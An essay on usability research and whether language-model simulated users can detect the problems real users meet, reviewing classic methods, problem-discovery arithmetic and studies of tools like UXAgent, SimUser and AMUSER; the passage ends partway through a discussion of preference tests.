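# Can Language Models Simulate End Users to Check Whether Their Own Work Is Fit for Use?

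## How usability research finds failures that appear only in use

Usability research studies whether people can do what they set out to do with a product, and where they go wrong when they cannot. Researchers watch people use a product, such as a website, a manual or a ticket machine, or have experts inspect it for likely problems. Developers can now also use language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to produce text, including computer code. They can tell a model to act as a user of the product, which makes it a *simulated user*, or ask the model that built the product to criticise its own work. Often the model is an *agent*, meaning that it acts through tools, for example by writing files, running code or clicking through a browser. Researchers judge these uses of language models by comparing them with the older methods, which also have faults.

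PGP 5.0, a program from the late 1990s for encrypting email, is a good example of a product that works but that people still fail to use correctly. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, chose it because its interface was good by the ordinary standards of consumer software, with labelled buttons, icons and pull-down menus. People who took the right steps sent encrypted messages that their correspondents could decrypt. But those steps depend on an idea most people have never encountered. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a private key, which decrypts it. To write secretly to a colleague, you need the colleague's public key, not your own.

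The usability test found failures that no test of the encryption code would have revealed. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted copy of a secret itinerary to five teammates. Four succeeded. Three mailed the secret without encryption, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it invisibly. He never found out how to encrypt anything. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their teammates could not read it. Another participant generated a key pair for each teammate, which nobody who understood the system would think of doing.

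### Fitness for use and usability

Manufacturers faced the same difficulty before software developers did. ASQ's *Joseph M. Juran*, an American professional society's profile of the quality engineer, lists the definition of quality as fitness for use among the ideas that made him known. *Introduction to Quality Planning* presents it alongside Philip Crosby's definition of quality as conformance to requirements. When the written requirements leave out something users need, a product can conform to them and still be unfit for use. A product is fit for use if it can serve its intended users' purposes in their circumstances, and hardly anyone can write all of that down in advance.

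The slogan may not be Juran's. Baudin (2024), in *What is Quality?*, warns that people often credit Juran with definitions that are hard to find in his publications, and notes that his handbook gives two meanings of quality: features that meet customers' needs, and freedom from deficiencies. Baudin also recounts Juran's distinction between true and substitute characteristics. True characteristics are what users want from a product, and often nobody can measure them. Substitute characteristics are measurable and help to predict the true ones. For example, a pastry shop cannot taste every cake, so it checks their diameter and sugar content. A cake with half the proper sugar is defective, but one with the right amount may still taste bad. Software tests are substitute characteristics in this sense, so they can reveal defects but cannot show that the software gives users what they want.

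For interactive products, the usual term is usability, which ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a product in a particular context effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort and money spent, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets the user's needs and expectations. On this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. The same copy of PGP 5.0 can be usable for a cryptographer and unusable for a campaign volunteer, so examining the software alone can't establish whether it is usable.

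The standard also calls what happened to the volunteers a "use error", meaning an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term includes being unable to finish the task but excludes malfunctions of the product. ISO prefers it to "user error" because that phrase blames the person. Users may not know that they have made a use error, as the man with the supposedly invisible encryption did not. Complaints and satisfaction surveys miss such errors because they reveal only the failures that people have noticed.

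### Why makers overlook these failures

Developers try out their own products, but they know how the products work and cannot easily set that knowledge aside. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in 1989. People who know something misjudge what others who don't know it will think, even when the misjudgement costs them money. Pamela Hinds brought the idea closer to product design in 1999 by asking people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. Those with more expertise predicted less accurately, and techniques meant to correct their underestimates did little to help.

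Whitten and Tygar observed that PGP 5.0 was simple to use for anyone who already understood the model behind it. A developer trying it out would fetch the recipient's public key without thinking, and so would never make the mistake that seven of the twelve participants made. Automated tests tend to miss such mistakes too, because the people who write them know the right sequence of steps.

### Testing with users and inspecting without them

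A usability test needs real users, or at least people like them. The researcher gives them realistic tasks and watches without helping. In the common thinking-aloud version, participants say what they are looking for, what they expect a button to do and what puzzles them as they work. Without this commentary, an observer who sees someone pause has to guess why. The researcher then writes down each point where a participant went wrong and merges the lists from all the sessions.

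Much of the skill in usability testing is in choosing the task. Whitten and Tygar point out that if a tester tells people to perform a security task they might never have thought of themselves, the test cannot show whether the software would have made them aware of it. To make their own test realistic, they let participants email imaginary teammates for help, and a test monitor answered in character with the least informative plausible reply. But the instructions asked for a signed and encrypted message, so the test measured whether people could work out how to protect a secret and gave little evidence of whether they would have thought to protect it.

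Usability inspection does not involve users. In a heuristic evaluation, each evaluator works alone, judging the interface against a short list of principles, such as giving feedback, preventing errors and providing clearly marked exits. The evaluators then pool their findings. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) proposed nine such heuristics. They can be presented in a single lecture and, by Nielsen and Molich's account, explain a very large proportion of the problems one sees in interfaces. Nielsen and Molich also conceded that most people might have thought the principles obvious if the experiments had not shown how hard they are to apply.

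The results of a heuristic evaluation depend heavily on who does it. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, found that usability specialists did better than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of interface under evaluation, did better still. On average, a single non-specialist found 22% of the known problems in a banking system with spoken menus, a usability specialist 41% and a double expert 60%. Knowing the field helped these evaluators, so the curse of knowledge cannot mean that knowledge is a handicap in itself. But a double expert, as Whitten and Tygar describe the role, also understands the skills, mindset and background of the software's users, an understanding that the maker of a product usually lacks.

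The cognitive walkthrough needs no users either, but its evaluators come closer to imagining one. They go through a task step by step and try to work out what a novice would understand at each point. It is also the inspection method that researchers have since had language models carry out. In the version that Cathleen Wharton and colleagues published in 1994, evaluators ask four questions at every step. PGP 5.0 provides an example for each question, though Whitten and Tygar did not sort their findings this way.

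1. Will users try to bring about the right effect? Two of the twelve participants never seemed aware that they had to obtain their teammates' keys.
2. Will they notice that the right action is available? The commands for fetching keys from a public server sat inside a menu, and nothing at the top level of the display showed that there was a server.
3. Will they connect the action with the effect they want? One button both decrypted messages and verified signatures, under an icon that suggested only decryption.
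4. Once they have acted, will they see that they have made progress? One participant spent 25 minutes sending test messages to her teammates to find out whether she had encrypted them.

Inspection is attractive partly because it is convenient. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used illustrative costs of $1,000 for each additional test user and $600 for each additional heuristic evaluator, and noted that with inspection the team doesn't have to recruit anyone or analyse records of sessions. But inspection gives no direct evidence of what users think, so the evaluator has to answer each of the four questions with a prediction, which can be wrong.

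### How many testers it takes

One participant will not run into every problem, so researchers need some idea of how many to recruit. Suppose that a single tester has a chance p of revealing a given problem. The chance that this tester misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n testers all miss it, if they are independent of one another, is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The expected share of problems that at least one of them reveals is then:

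share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to data from five user tests and six heuristic evaluations and got an average p of 0.31. At that rate, one tester finds 31% of the problems, two find 52% and three find 67%. Five find 84%, because the share they miss is 0.69^5, or about 16%. Ten would find 98%. The usual advice to test with five people is based on this arithmetic, but the paper's cost calculations for a medium-large project put the best ratio of benefit to cost at about three test users, and each further user was still worth the expense up to fifteen.

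Across the studies, p varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest value came from a user test of an integrated office suite, in which fifteen participants revealed 145 problems, 76 of which turned up with only one participant. At p = 0.12, five testers find 47% of the problems, and a team needs fifteen to find the share that five find at the average rate. A team can estimate p from its own early sessions, but the estimate is poor if there are few of them. When Nielsen and Landauer extrapolated the total number of problems from four testers, the standard deviation of their estimates was 21% of the number actually observed. With six testers, it fell to 9%.

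The formula assumes that one tester's result does not affect another's. That seems reasonable for heuristic evaluators who work separately. In a user test, a problem counts as found only if the participant runs into it and the experimenter recognises it. An experimenter who half noticed a problem in the first session is more likely to recognise it in the third, so the sessions are not fully independent. Five runs of the same language model would violate the assumption much more severely if the model overlooks the same things each time.

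It also wrongly treats all problems as equally easy to find. Suppose half the problems in an interface each affect 57% of users and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84% of the problems. They would actually find nearly all of the common problems but only about 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall. *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, by the usability consultancy MeasuringU, gives the defensible version of the claim, which is that five users reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks those five attempted. Nobody knows how many problems there are in all. The formula also doesn't account for severity, and a rare problem can still be serious.

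### Evaluators disagree about what they saw

Even with recordings of real users, evaluators have to decide what counts as a problem. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together, the evaluators listed 93 problems. All four found 20% of these, while 46% were each found by only one evaluator.

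These figures suggest that some problems were obvious to every evaluator, while many others were noticed or thought worth reporting by only one. Inattention alone would not produce this pattern. If every evaluator had the same chance of noticing each problem, a chance of roughly 0.35 would leave close to half of the problems with a single finder, as in the study, but all four evaluators would have found only about 2%.

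*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen) reviewed eleven studies of thinking aloud, heuristic evaluation and the cognitive walkthrough, and found the effect with all three methods, among novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, according to a summary of this work in MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) studied the effect again with 19 experienced professionals and recordings of five users. The nine professionals who analysed moderated sessions each reported, on average, 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them.

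Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, has made a long series of such comparisons. In the ninth, he gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental website. They reported more than 200 problems, but few of these were reported by more than half of the professionals, who also often disagreed about how severe a problem was. In an earlier comparison, described by Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), 17 top-level teams chose their own approach to evaluating the booking system of a New York hotel. Eight used heuristic evaluation and nine ran usability tests. The teams differed greatly, including in the number of problems they reported, so the list of defects a client received would have depended heavily on which team it hired.

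A problem that only one evaluator reports may be a real one that the others missed, or a false alarm that would trouble no actual user. Inspections are more prone to false alarms than tests, because an evaluator can record a problem without seeing a user run into it. Whitten and Tygar argue similarly in favour of their own test that the hints some participants extracted by email might have hidden a few problems but could not have produced false ones.

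It is hard to prove that a reported usability problem is a false alarm. In their walkthrough of PGP 5.0, Whitten and Tygar objected to the quill pen icon for signing a message because a quill gives users no hint that they sign with their private key. In the test, everyone who managed to send an encrypted message also managed to sign it. This did not prove the icon harmless, because the task had asked for a signature and the researchers could not tell whether participants attached any meaning to giving one. Participants may have had the misunderstanding that the walkthrough predicted without it visibly affecting what they did in the 90-minute test.

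### Measuring a tester against real users

*Precision* and *recall* measure false alarms and missed problems separately. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that are reported. If an interface has 40 real problems and an evaluator reports 50, of which 20 are real, precision is 40% and recall is 50%. The problem-discovery formula covers only recall and has no term for false alarms, so adding evaluators always appears to help, even when many of the problems they add are false alarms that would waste developers' time.

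A method is *reliable* if it gives the same answer when someone repeats it, and *valid* if its answer is the one that real users would give. The evaluator effect is a failure of reliability, because different people watched the same recordings and reported different findings. A language model could be more reliable without being more valid. For example, it could report the same twelve problems on every run while users run into twelve different ones.

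Human testing is still the standard for judging models, because a failure in use is by definition something that happens to people. But human testing is unreliable, which affects how a model's score should be read. A model that reports 33% of the problems a panel of professionals has compiled from recorded sessions matches the average professional in the 2014 study. The comparison slightly favours the professionals, because everything each of them reported went into the combined list and so counted as real. If a model reports a problem outside the list, it counts as a false alarm, even if a user would eventually have run into it.

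## The view that simulated users find most usability problems

Some developers of simulated users think that a team can learn of most of the problems real users would have with a product by sending a handful of simulated users through it. The average professional tester finds about a third of the problems on a panel's combined list, and these developers think a language model can find far more for a few dollars.

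Part of the case for simulated users is that testing with real people is expensive and hard to arrange early in a project. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) cites estimates that a usability test with five participants can cost $10,000 to $50,000. Early on, getting users involved may be a bigger obstacle than money. Interviews with ten design practitioners for SimUser, a simulated-user tool from 2024, found that designers working on prototypes struggle to involve users and often rely on their own experience and empathy. But because designers already know their product, they can find it hard to see it as a new user would, a problem known as the curse of knowledge. Their realistic alternative to a simulated user is often no user at all, so even a mediocre simulated user helps if its false alarms don't take too long to check.

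The other part of the argument is that a simulated user doesn't have to behave just like a person to find a problem. It might be unnaturally patient, write like a consultant and choose a different jacket from the one a person would choose, and still notice that the checkout page has no way back. The team can then open the page and check. Each simulated user also doesn't have to match a particular person. *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) found that agents built from interviews with knowledge workers didn't reproduce those individuals' responses but came close to the group's. The study tested reactions to new product concepts, not usability, but a designer with thousands of users also cares more about the group than about any one person in it.

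These developers mostly don't propose to end testing with people. UXAgent's developers want researchers to try out a study on simulated users before running it with real ones, and SimUser's developers describe its output as inspiration for designers. The bold part of the view is its claim that simulated users find most usability problems.

### How a simulated usability test works

UXAgent is a useful example because other researchers have used it in their own studies. A persona generator first writes a profile for each simulated participant. A language model then takes on one persona and a goal, and repeatedly plans a step, acts and looks at the result. In a slower, parallel loop, the model reflects on what has happened so far and produces stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Both loops write to a shared memory, from which the model retrieves whatever is recent, relevant and important.

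The model reaches the website through a browser connector. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the connector strips each page down to meaningful elements, such as product titles and buttons, and discards the styling. The model replies with one of six actions, such as clicking, typing or going back, and the connector carries it out. UXAgent therefore never sees the page as a person does, and can read the label of a grey button on a grey background as easily as any other.

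After a session, the researcher can read a log of each action and the reasons the model gave for it, replay the session, or interview the simulated user about it. In the developers' trial, 60 simulated shoppers, spread evenly across genders and income brackets, visited a mock online shop to buy a jacket. Forty-five bought something, and the other 15 left without buying anything. A session took about nine actions at eight seconds each, or just over a minute.

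According to the abstract of the UXAgent paper, 16 user experience (UX) researchers evaluated the system. They praised its innovation and expressed concerns about the future of such agents in UX studies. The evaluation that the paper describes in detail had five participants, with one to six years' experience. They liked interviewing the simulated shoppers best, rating it 4.8 out of 5, and one said it is hard to find even five or ten people for a pilot study. They rated the realism of the data only 3. They also worried that the model relied on stereotypes about how men and women shop, and found its long records of reasoning hard to read.

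Most of the five researchers noticed that non-binary shoppers bought less often than the others. One suspected that the shop had few unisex jackets, and found a log in which a non-binary shopper searched for a unisex jacket, opened a women's jacket and bought nothing. UXAgent's developers consider this useful early feedback. It may be, but the difference in purchases may also reflect how the model expects a non-binary person to shop, and without human shoppers for comparison there was no way to tell. The same researcher also remarked on how many shoppers named Jake had bought a jacket, although the names were random.

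### What GPT-4 found and missed

The clearest figures for coverage come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have long since surpassed. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods researchers used to get them are still relevant.

SimUser uses two copies of GPT-4, one to describe the app screen by screen and the other to play the user. It was tested on two prototypes of a simple exercise app for a smartwatch, which 24 students and 24 older adults also tried. After each person recorded a run, an experimenter went back through the screens with them and helped them identify problems. SimUser made ten runs for each age group on each prototype, 40 in all. Two annotators then sorted everything the people and simulated users said into themes. A person's remark counted as covered if its theme also came up in SimUser's output. By this measure, SimUser covered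 2,299 of 2,875 remarks, or 80%.

SimUser's developers take this to mean that it can cover most of the usability issues people raise. But nearly half of the remarks were about how people read the screen and what they pressed, and SimUser matched 93% of these. It matched 68% of the remarks in the five categories of usability feedback (79% for the older adults and 58% for the students). Some of those remarks were about what people liked or could do without, not about problems.

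SimUser missed the confusing navigation that students complained of on certain screens of one prototype. It also struggled to suggest the custom gestures that students wanted, and it could not compare the app with other running apps, as seven participants did. GPT-4 worked through deep menus more readily than people did, and tended to call a design satisfactory unless prompted to be critical. In addition, 45.5% of SimUser's feedback matched nothing that any person had said. Some of this was sensible, such as a request for emergency help from a user with high blood pressure, but the developers warned that the extra feedback could make the real problems harder to find.

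Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 as an inspector rather than a simulated user. They gave it screenshots of four tasks in each of two phone apps, one for renting a home and one for learning languages, and prompted it to find at least two violations of each of ten heuristics. Five freelance UX practitioners, paid $30 each, inspected each app from the same screenshots. To compile a full list of problems, the researchers pooled the findings of GPT-4, the practitioners and five trained research assistants, then merged duplicates and removed anything they judged not to be a problem. This left 133 problems in the rental app and 113 in the language app.

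| | Rental app: GPT-4 | Rental app: five experts pooled | Language app: GPT-4 | Language app: five experts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 97 (73%) | 76 (57%) | 87 (77%) | 71 (63%) |
| Non-problems reported | 43 | 6 | 52 | 3 |
| Precision | 69% | 93% | 63% | 96% |
| Problems found that span several screens | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

GPT-4 found more usability problems than five experts combined, and about four times as many as the average expert. But no users took part, so a problem counted as real if the researchers accepted it. Each problem that only GPT-4 reported also lengthened the list used for scoring, which raised GPT-4's score and lowered the experts'. GPT-4 did not lead on the 14 problems that the researchers rated most severe, finding 9 while the experts found 10. At the next level of severity, it found 25 of 31 and the experts found 17.

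Some of the false alarms came from misreading the screen, as when GPT-4 criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon. GPT-4 also missed some inconsistencies that show only when someone compares screens. One expert noticed that the language app switched between "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions". *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?* (2024) introduced UX-LLM, another tool from this period, which examined the screens of iPhone apps one at a time and so was unlikely to catch these inconsistencies. Newer agents click through the product themselves, so this weakness may have shrunk.

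### Newer systems and other yardsticks

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and compares what they do. AgentA/B replaces the visitors with simulated users. Sun and colleagues report that AgentA/B showed simulated users can detect usability improvements between versions. Detecting an improvement helps a team choose between two designs, but it doesn't identify the problems that remain in the better one.

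Sun and colleagues compared simulated shoppers with the people they imitated. Forty Americans each used Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, for two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers turned each person's answers about their background, habits and personality into a persona. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running inside UXAgent, then repeated the tasks as that person and filled in the same questionnaire.

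Several results were encouraging. Simulated and human shoppers had conversations of about the same length, and their ratings of Rufus's helpfulness, coherence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The simulated shoppers also scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching people's decisions on whether to buy, but every participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1. Person and simulation chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Supporters of this view can reasonably reply that a tester doesn't need to choose the same product as a real shopper.

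The complaints are harder to explain away. One participant was frustrated that Rufus got her gender wrong and showed her men's clothes. Others disliked seeing fewer options than in an ordinary search.

The simulated shoppers rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised. If they had been the only testers, Amazon would have heard little about either failure. Sun and colleagues contradict themselves on which group was more likely to prefer Rufus to ordinary search, so that result is best left aside.

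*UXBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a critique by whether acting on it improves the interface, so it doesn't need a full list of problems. The benchmark has 41 small websites, 11 based on real products and 30 synthetic. A model clicks through each site, and the software doesn't let it finish until it has gathered enough evidence. The model then writes a report, a coding agent edits the site accordingly, and GPT-5.4-Mini scores the result from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of usability.

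Reports from all eight models led to slightly better sites on average. The original sites averaged 3.27, and the repaired sites averaged from 3.41 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports to 3.49 with GPT-5.4's. Since 5 means no meaningful problems, even the best reports closed only about an eighth of the gap. The reports may have been better than that suggests, because the coding agent had to preserve the original design and may have fixed some problems badly. But the main comparison is with the unrepaired site, so the agent might have made some of the improvements without a report. Six people with UX or front-end experience also rated the repaired sites, without knowing which model had written the report, and their ratings broadly agreed with the automated scores.

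AMUSER, a September 2026 system, returns to simulated users but shows them screenshots of the page. The simulated user records its thoughts and emotions at each step, and a model turns the record into a ranked list of recommendations. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports running it on ten live websites of British banks and fashion retailers. In a comparison on 30 simulations, a judge found 45% of AMUSER's recommendations useful, against 24% of those based on UXAgent's simulations and 14% of those based on the homepage's code alone. A session cost $0.48 with AMUSER and $4.41 with UXAgent, so even 60 sessions with UXAgent would cost only about $265.

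This is good evidence that using a site reveals things that reading its code does not. It is weaker evidence about how many of the recommendations would help real users, because GPT-5.4 judged them. Chowdhury and colleagues checked its judgments against those of three annotators on 43 recommendations and found it too generous. After they told it to be more conservative, it agreed moderately well with the annotators. Even GPT-5.4 rated more than half of AMUSER's recommendations as not useful. It rated only 20% of those about the visual interface as useful, no better than UXAgent's share. No one listed the problems on the ten sites, so the study can't estimate recall, the share of problems found.

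Someone also has to read all this output. Holter, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *UXCascade*, observe that useful findings are often hard to spot because the output lacks structure, and they offer a tool that groups findings by the simulated users' traits, goals and outcomes. Deciding which complaints to act on may take more effort than running another hundred simulated users.

### Whether a few simulated users are enough

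Some who hold this view also apply the problem-discovery formula, the usual argument for testing with five people, to simulated users. Sharma, Phatak and colleagues at Walmart argue in *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail* that the formula "extends naturally" to AI personas, and that a small set of them will therefore reveal most usability problems. They asked 5 Canadian and 11 Mexican personas about a button labelled "Quick Add with AI" and compared the answers with those of real participants. Both the personas and the participants said they worried that the feature would add the wrong brand, preferred suggestions to automatic additions and were unsure how it differed from ordinary search.

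Agreement on such themes is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the formula holds. To apply it, a team needs to know what share of the problems one persona finds, and Sharma and colleagues report neither that share nor any count of problems. Their workflow also has the team revise the prompts and rerun the simulation whenever the personas disagree with real users. This makes agreement easier to reach on questions that people have already answered. The personas also sometimes assumed they understood how the feature worked when people did not know whether it would act on its own. A tester that makes this assumption will overlook the same kind of problem as the product's designers.

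The GPT-4 studies allow a rough check of the formula. In the rental app, the average expert found 18% of the problems, so the formula predicts that five experts would find 63%. They found 57%. In the language app, it predicts 61%, and they found 63%. GPT-4 found 73% of the rental app's problems in one run, so a second independent run should have brought the total to 93%. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the exercise over three months, GPT-4 mostly reported the same issues in different words. SimUser also levelled off. Five of its runs produced over 90% of what ten produced, but all ten missed about a third of what people had said about the app's usability.

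## The view that simulated users cannot stand in for people

Many UX researchers and social scientists doubt that running more simulated users would close such gaps. User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* surveyed 150 research professionals in 2026. The consultancy Development Corporate read the data as showing that 47% were sceptical of simulated users, 17% opposed using them in research and only five people were enthusiastic.

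The sceptics disagree about how much to rule out. *Real Users vs. Synthetic* (2026), from the design agency Blink UX, still recommends simulated users for trying out interview questions and evaluating early concepts. Lewis and Sauro's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* reports that Chris Chapman, who has worked as a researcher at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, thinks synthetic data has no place in survey research.

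Critics often conflate the claim that simulations misjudge what people like with the claim that they miss where people fail. Someone can like a design but get lost in it, or think a page is ugly but find everything on it, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other. Sauro and Lewis, in *Assistant, Analyst, and User*, similarly separate synthetic attitudes from synthetic actions. They see some promise in simulating actions and much less evidence for simulating attitudes, but one of their consultancy's experiments suggests the opposite.

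### A model knows too much

A model told to act as someone who knows nothing about tax still has information about what each tax form is for. This is the curse of knowledge again, and a team can't avoid it by choosing a model that has no information about tax.

In February 2024, MeasuringU asked 33 Americans where they would look for ten pieces of information in the menus of the US tax agency's website, and asked ChatGPT-4 the same questions five times. The people chose correctly about 51% of the time, and the best of them got nine out of ten. ChatGPT got all ten in one run and nine in each of the others. Only 15% of the people found the form for a worker whose income tax and Social Security had been withheld, while ChatGPT found it every time. If ChatGPT had been the only tester, the menus would have looked almost faultless. ChatGPT had an advantage, though, because it saw the whole menu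 at once, while people had to open it level by level.

The best reply is that a model doesn't have to forget anything if it can estimate what other people don't know. MeasuringU also asked ChatGPT how easy an average person would find each task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Its ratings differed from people's by 0.7 points on average, and the correlation across the ten tasks was 0.62. So ChatGPT predicted people's ratings fairly well, even though it failed to imitate their behaviour. But its largest error was on the task where a warning would have been most useful, the withholding form, which it rated 6 and people rated 4.

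MeasuringU also suggests that if ChatGPT can't find something, users probably can't either. In four of five runs, ChatGPT missed the page on contribution limits for a retirement account, and people most often called finding that page the hardest task. However, ChatGPT found it in four of five runs once the researchers moved that branch of the menu to the top of the prompt, so its earlier failures may have had little to do with the menu's wording.

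The argument from competence would be much weaker if simulated users failed at the same steps as people, about as often, without being told which steps those were. Walkthrough studies and first-click studies such as *What Would GPT Click* (2026) test for this kind of match.

A related worry is that models tend to infer what the designer intended. Designers choose labels to point towards the right action, and a model trying to finish a task will look for a reading of the page that makes this possible, whereas a person may take the first link that looks plausible. In *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in vizron, a simulated user that clicks through websites and thinks aloud. There was a tension between pursuing the goal and behaving like the persona.

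The proposed remedy is to have one part of the system operate the browser and another guide the persona's behaviour. If that works, the problem can be solved by engineering. Defenders of simulated users can add that human experts also know the intended path when they inspect a design, and still find problems with it. A good test would be a page with a wrong turn that many people are known to take. If simulated users took it about as often, it would be hard to argue that they were following the designer's intentions.

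### A model has nothing at stake

Real users get tired, get interrupted and worry about losing money. A model can write about all of this, but it loses nothing if a payment goes to the wrong account. In *From Prompts to Users*, a master's thesis on the limits of synthetic participants, Jirásková (2026) observes that a model can "comment on trust without being exposed to risk".

ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024) recounts how Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, a UX consultancy, compared people's answers with those of simulated users. Some of the simulated users came from a firm called Synthetic Users, and Rosala and Moran made others with ChatGPT. One simulated user said it finished all its online courses and joined the forums to meet fellow learners. Real users often didn't finish, and avoided the forums because they found them contrived. Radical Product, which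 describes this example, adds that Nielsen Norman Group's main business is user research, so sceptics might expect it to conclude that simulated users cannot stand in for people. But the error is still serious for a designer, because a course provider that relied on the simulated learner would not know that people were dropping out, or at which lesson.

Participants in usability tests often have little at stake either. The volunteers who struggled with PGP 5.0 were protecting the secrets of an imaginary campaign, and MeasuringU's participants were not looking for their own tax refunds. Jirásková points out more broadly that limited time, access and samples also constrain research with people. A model might also predict when people will give up without getting tired itself. A team could test this by comparing the pages at which people and simulated users abandon a long form. If both groups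 left at the same pages in similar numbers, the model's lack of fatigue would not matter for predicting where people give up.

The argument is stronger for trust, accessibility and long-term use, which Jirásková considers the least suitable subjects for simulation. She thinks synthetic participants are most useful for tasks that depend on explicit knowledge, such as analyzing navigation. The tax website is a difficult case for her view, because ChatGPT navigated it far better than the people it was supposed to represent.

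### Simulated answers vary too little

A product has to work for unusual users as well as typical ones. Simulated users tend to resemble each other more than people do, so adding more of them may reveal few new problems. *LLMs as a Tool for User Experience Research* (Suslova, 2025) compared interviews of five women in Tallinn about food delivery with interviews that ChatGPT generated from the same guide. The generated interviews repeated similar points and lacked the variety of the real ones.

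Low variety also distorts statistics. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that simulated survey respondents used too narrow a range of answers and answered related questions too consistently. Researchers who use such data as a pilot study will overestimate the size of the effect they are looking for and then recruit too few people to detect it.

Supporters can reply that finding common problems doesn't require much variety, and that developers can train models on more varied data. HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* reports that people's responses vary much more than model-written ones, which is why HumanLM's developers chose to train on real responses. To refute the argument, simulated users would need the right amount of variety, and the unusual answers would also have to come from the simulations of people who would really give them. Otherwise, a team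 couldn't tell which users would have trouble.

### A simulation cannot supply missing facts

Suppose the nurses on a ward share one tablet, so whoever picks it up usually finds a colleague's half-finished form. A researcher who spent an hour there would notice this, but a simulated nurse can account for it only if the prompt or the training data includes it, or enough clues to infer it.

This makes a successful simulation hard to interpret. The consulting firm EY used a simulation by the company Aaru to reproduce a survey of 3,600 people about wealth. EY reported that the simulated results agreed strongly with the survey's and took one day to produce instead of six months. The UX strategist Constantine Papas, cited by Lewis and Sauro, objects that the models had already been trained on this data. If so, the simulation was retrieving the survey's results rather than predicting them.

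A simulation that accurately reproduces how people behave now may still be wrong about how a change would affect them. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) simulated participants in vaccination trials with GPT-4o and four open-weight models. The models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, both when the models were used as released and when they were trained further on related trials and surveys. Their estimates of the interventions' effects varied erratically in size and even in direction. Training on numerical data could teach a model to reproduce the observed outcomes without teaching it how an intervention changes them. A redesigned page is also an intervention, so a simulation that matches customers' behaviour on the old page provides only limited evidence of how they would behave on the new one.

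The best reply is that the product contains much of the missing information, and an agent can find it by clicking through pages that nobody has written about. Teams can also supply facts about their users. Lewis and Sauro, in *What Are the Different Types of Synthetic Users?*, rank simulated users by how much real data they draw on, from a one-line role to a "digital twin" built from detailed data about one person. But someone has to collect that data first, and it will contain only what they thought to ask or happened to see. The most convincing counterexample would be a simulation that predicted, in writing, a surprising fact about users before anyone had studied them.

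### Twenty-nine preference tests, simulated six ways

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether models can predict what people like in a design. The three researchers work at UXtweak, which provides a platform for running studies with people. They obtained 29 preference tests from 29 organisations, with 2,073 participants and 78 tasks. In each task, participants chose the one they preferred from two or more versions of a design, such as an app screen, a notification, an illustration or a piece of text. Participants also answered follow-up questions, often about the reasons for their choice.

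Kuric and colleagues gave the models the same images and questions. In the baseline version, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personalities, and produced answers for 20 people at a time. Each of the other five versions changed one thing. One used GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons before it answers. Two changed settings that control how random the output is. Another simulated each person separately, and the last removed the details about the audience. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

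The main measure was whether the simulated votes were distributed differently from the real ones, by a statistical test.

| Version | Tasks with significantly different votes |
|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-4.1, detailed audience | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| Lower temperature (less random) | 41% |
| Lower top-p (fewer unlikely words) | 38% |
| One person at a time | 91% |
| No details about the audience | 46% |

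If simulated and real votes came from the same population, only about 5% of tasks should differ by chance. The baseline picked the people's favourite design in 53% of tasks. That is better than guessing, which would have scored under half because some tasks had more than two options, but a designer who followed its choices would still have picked the wrong version nearly half the time.

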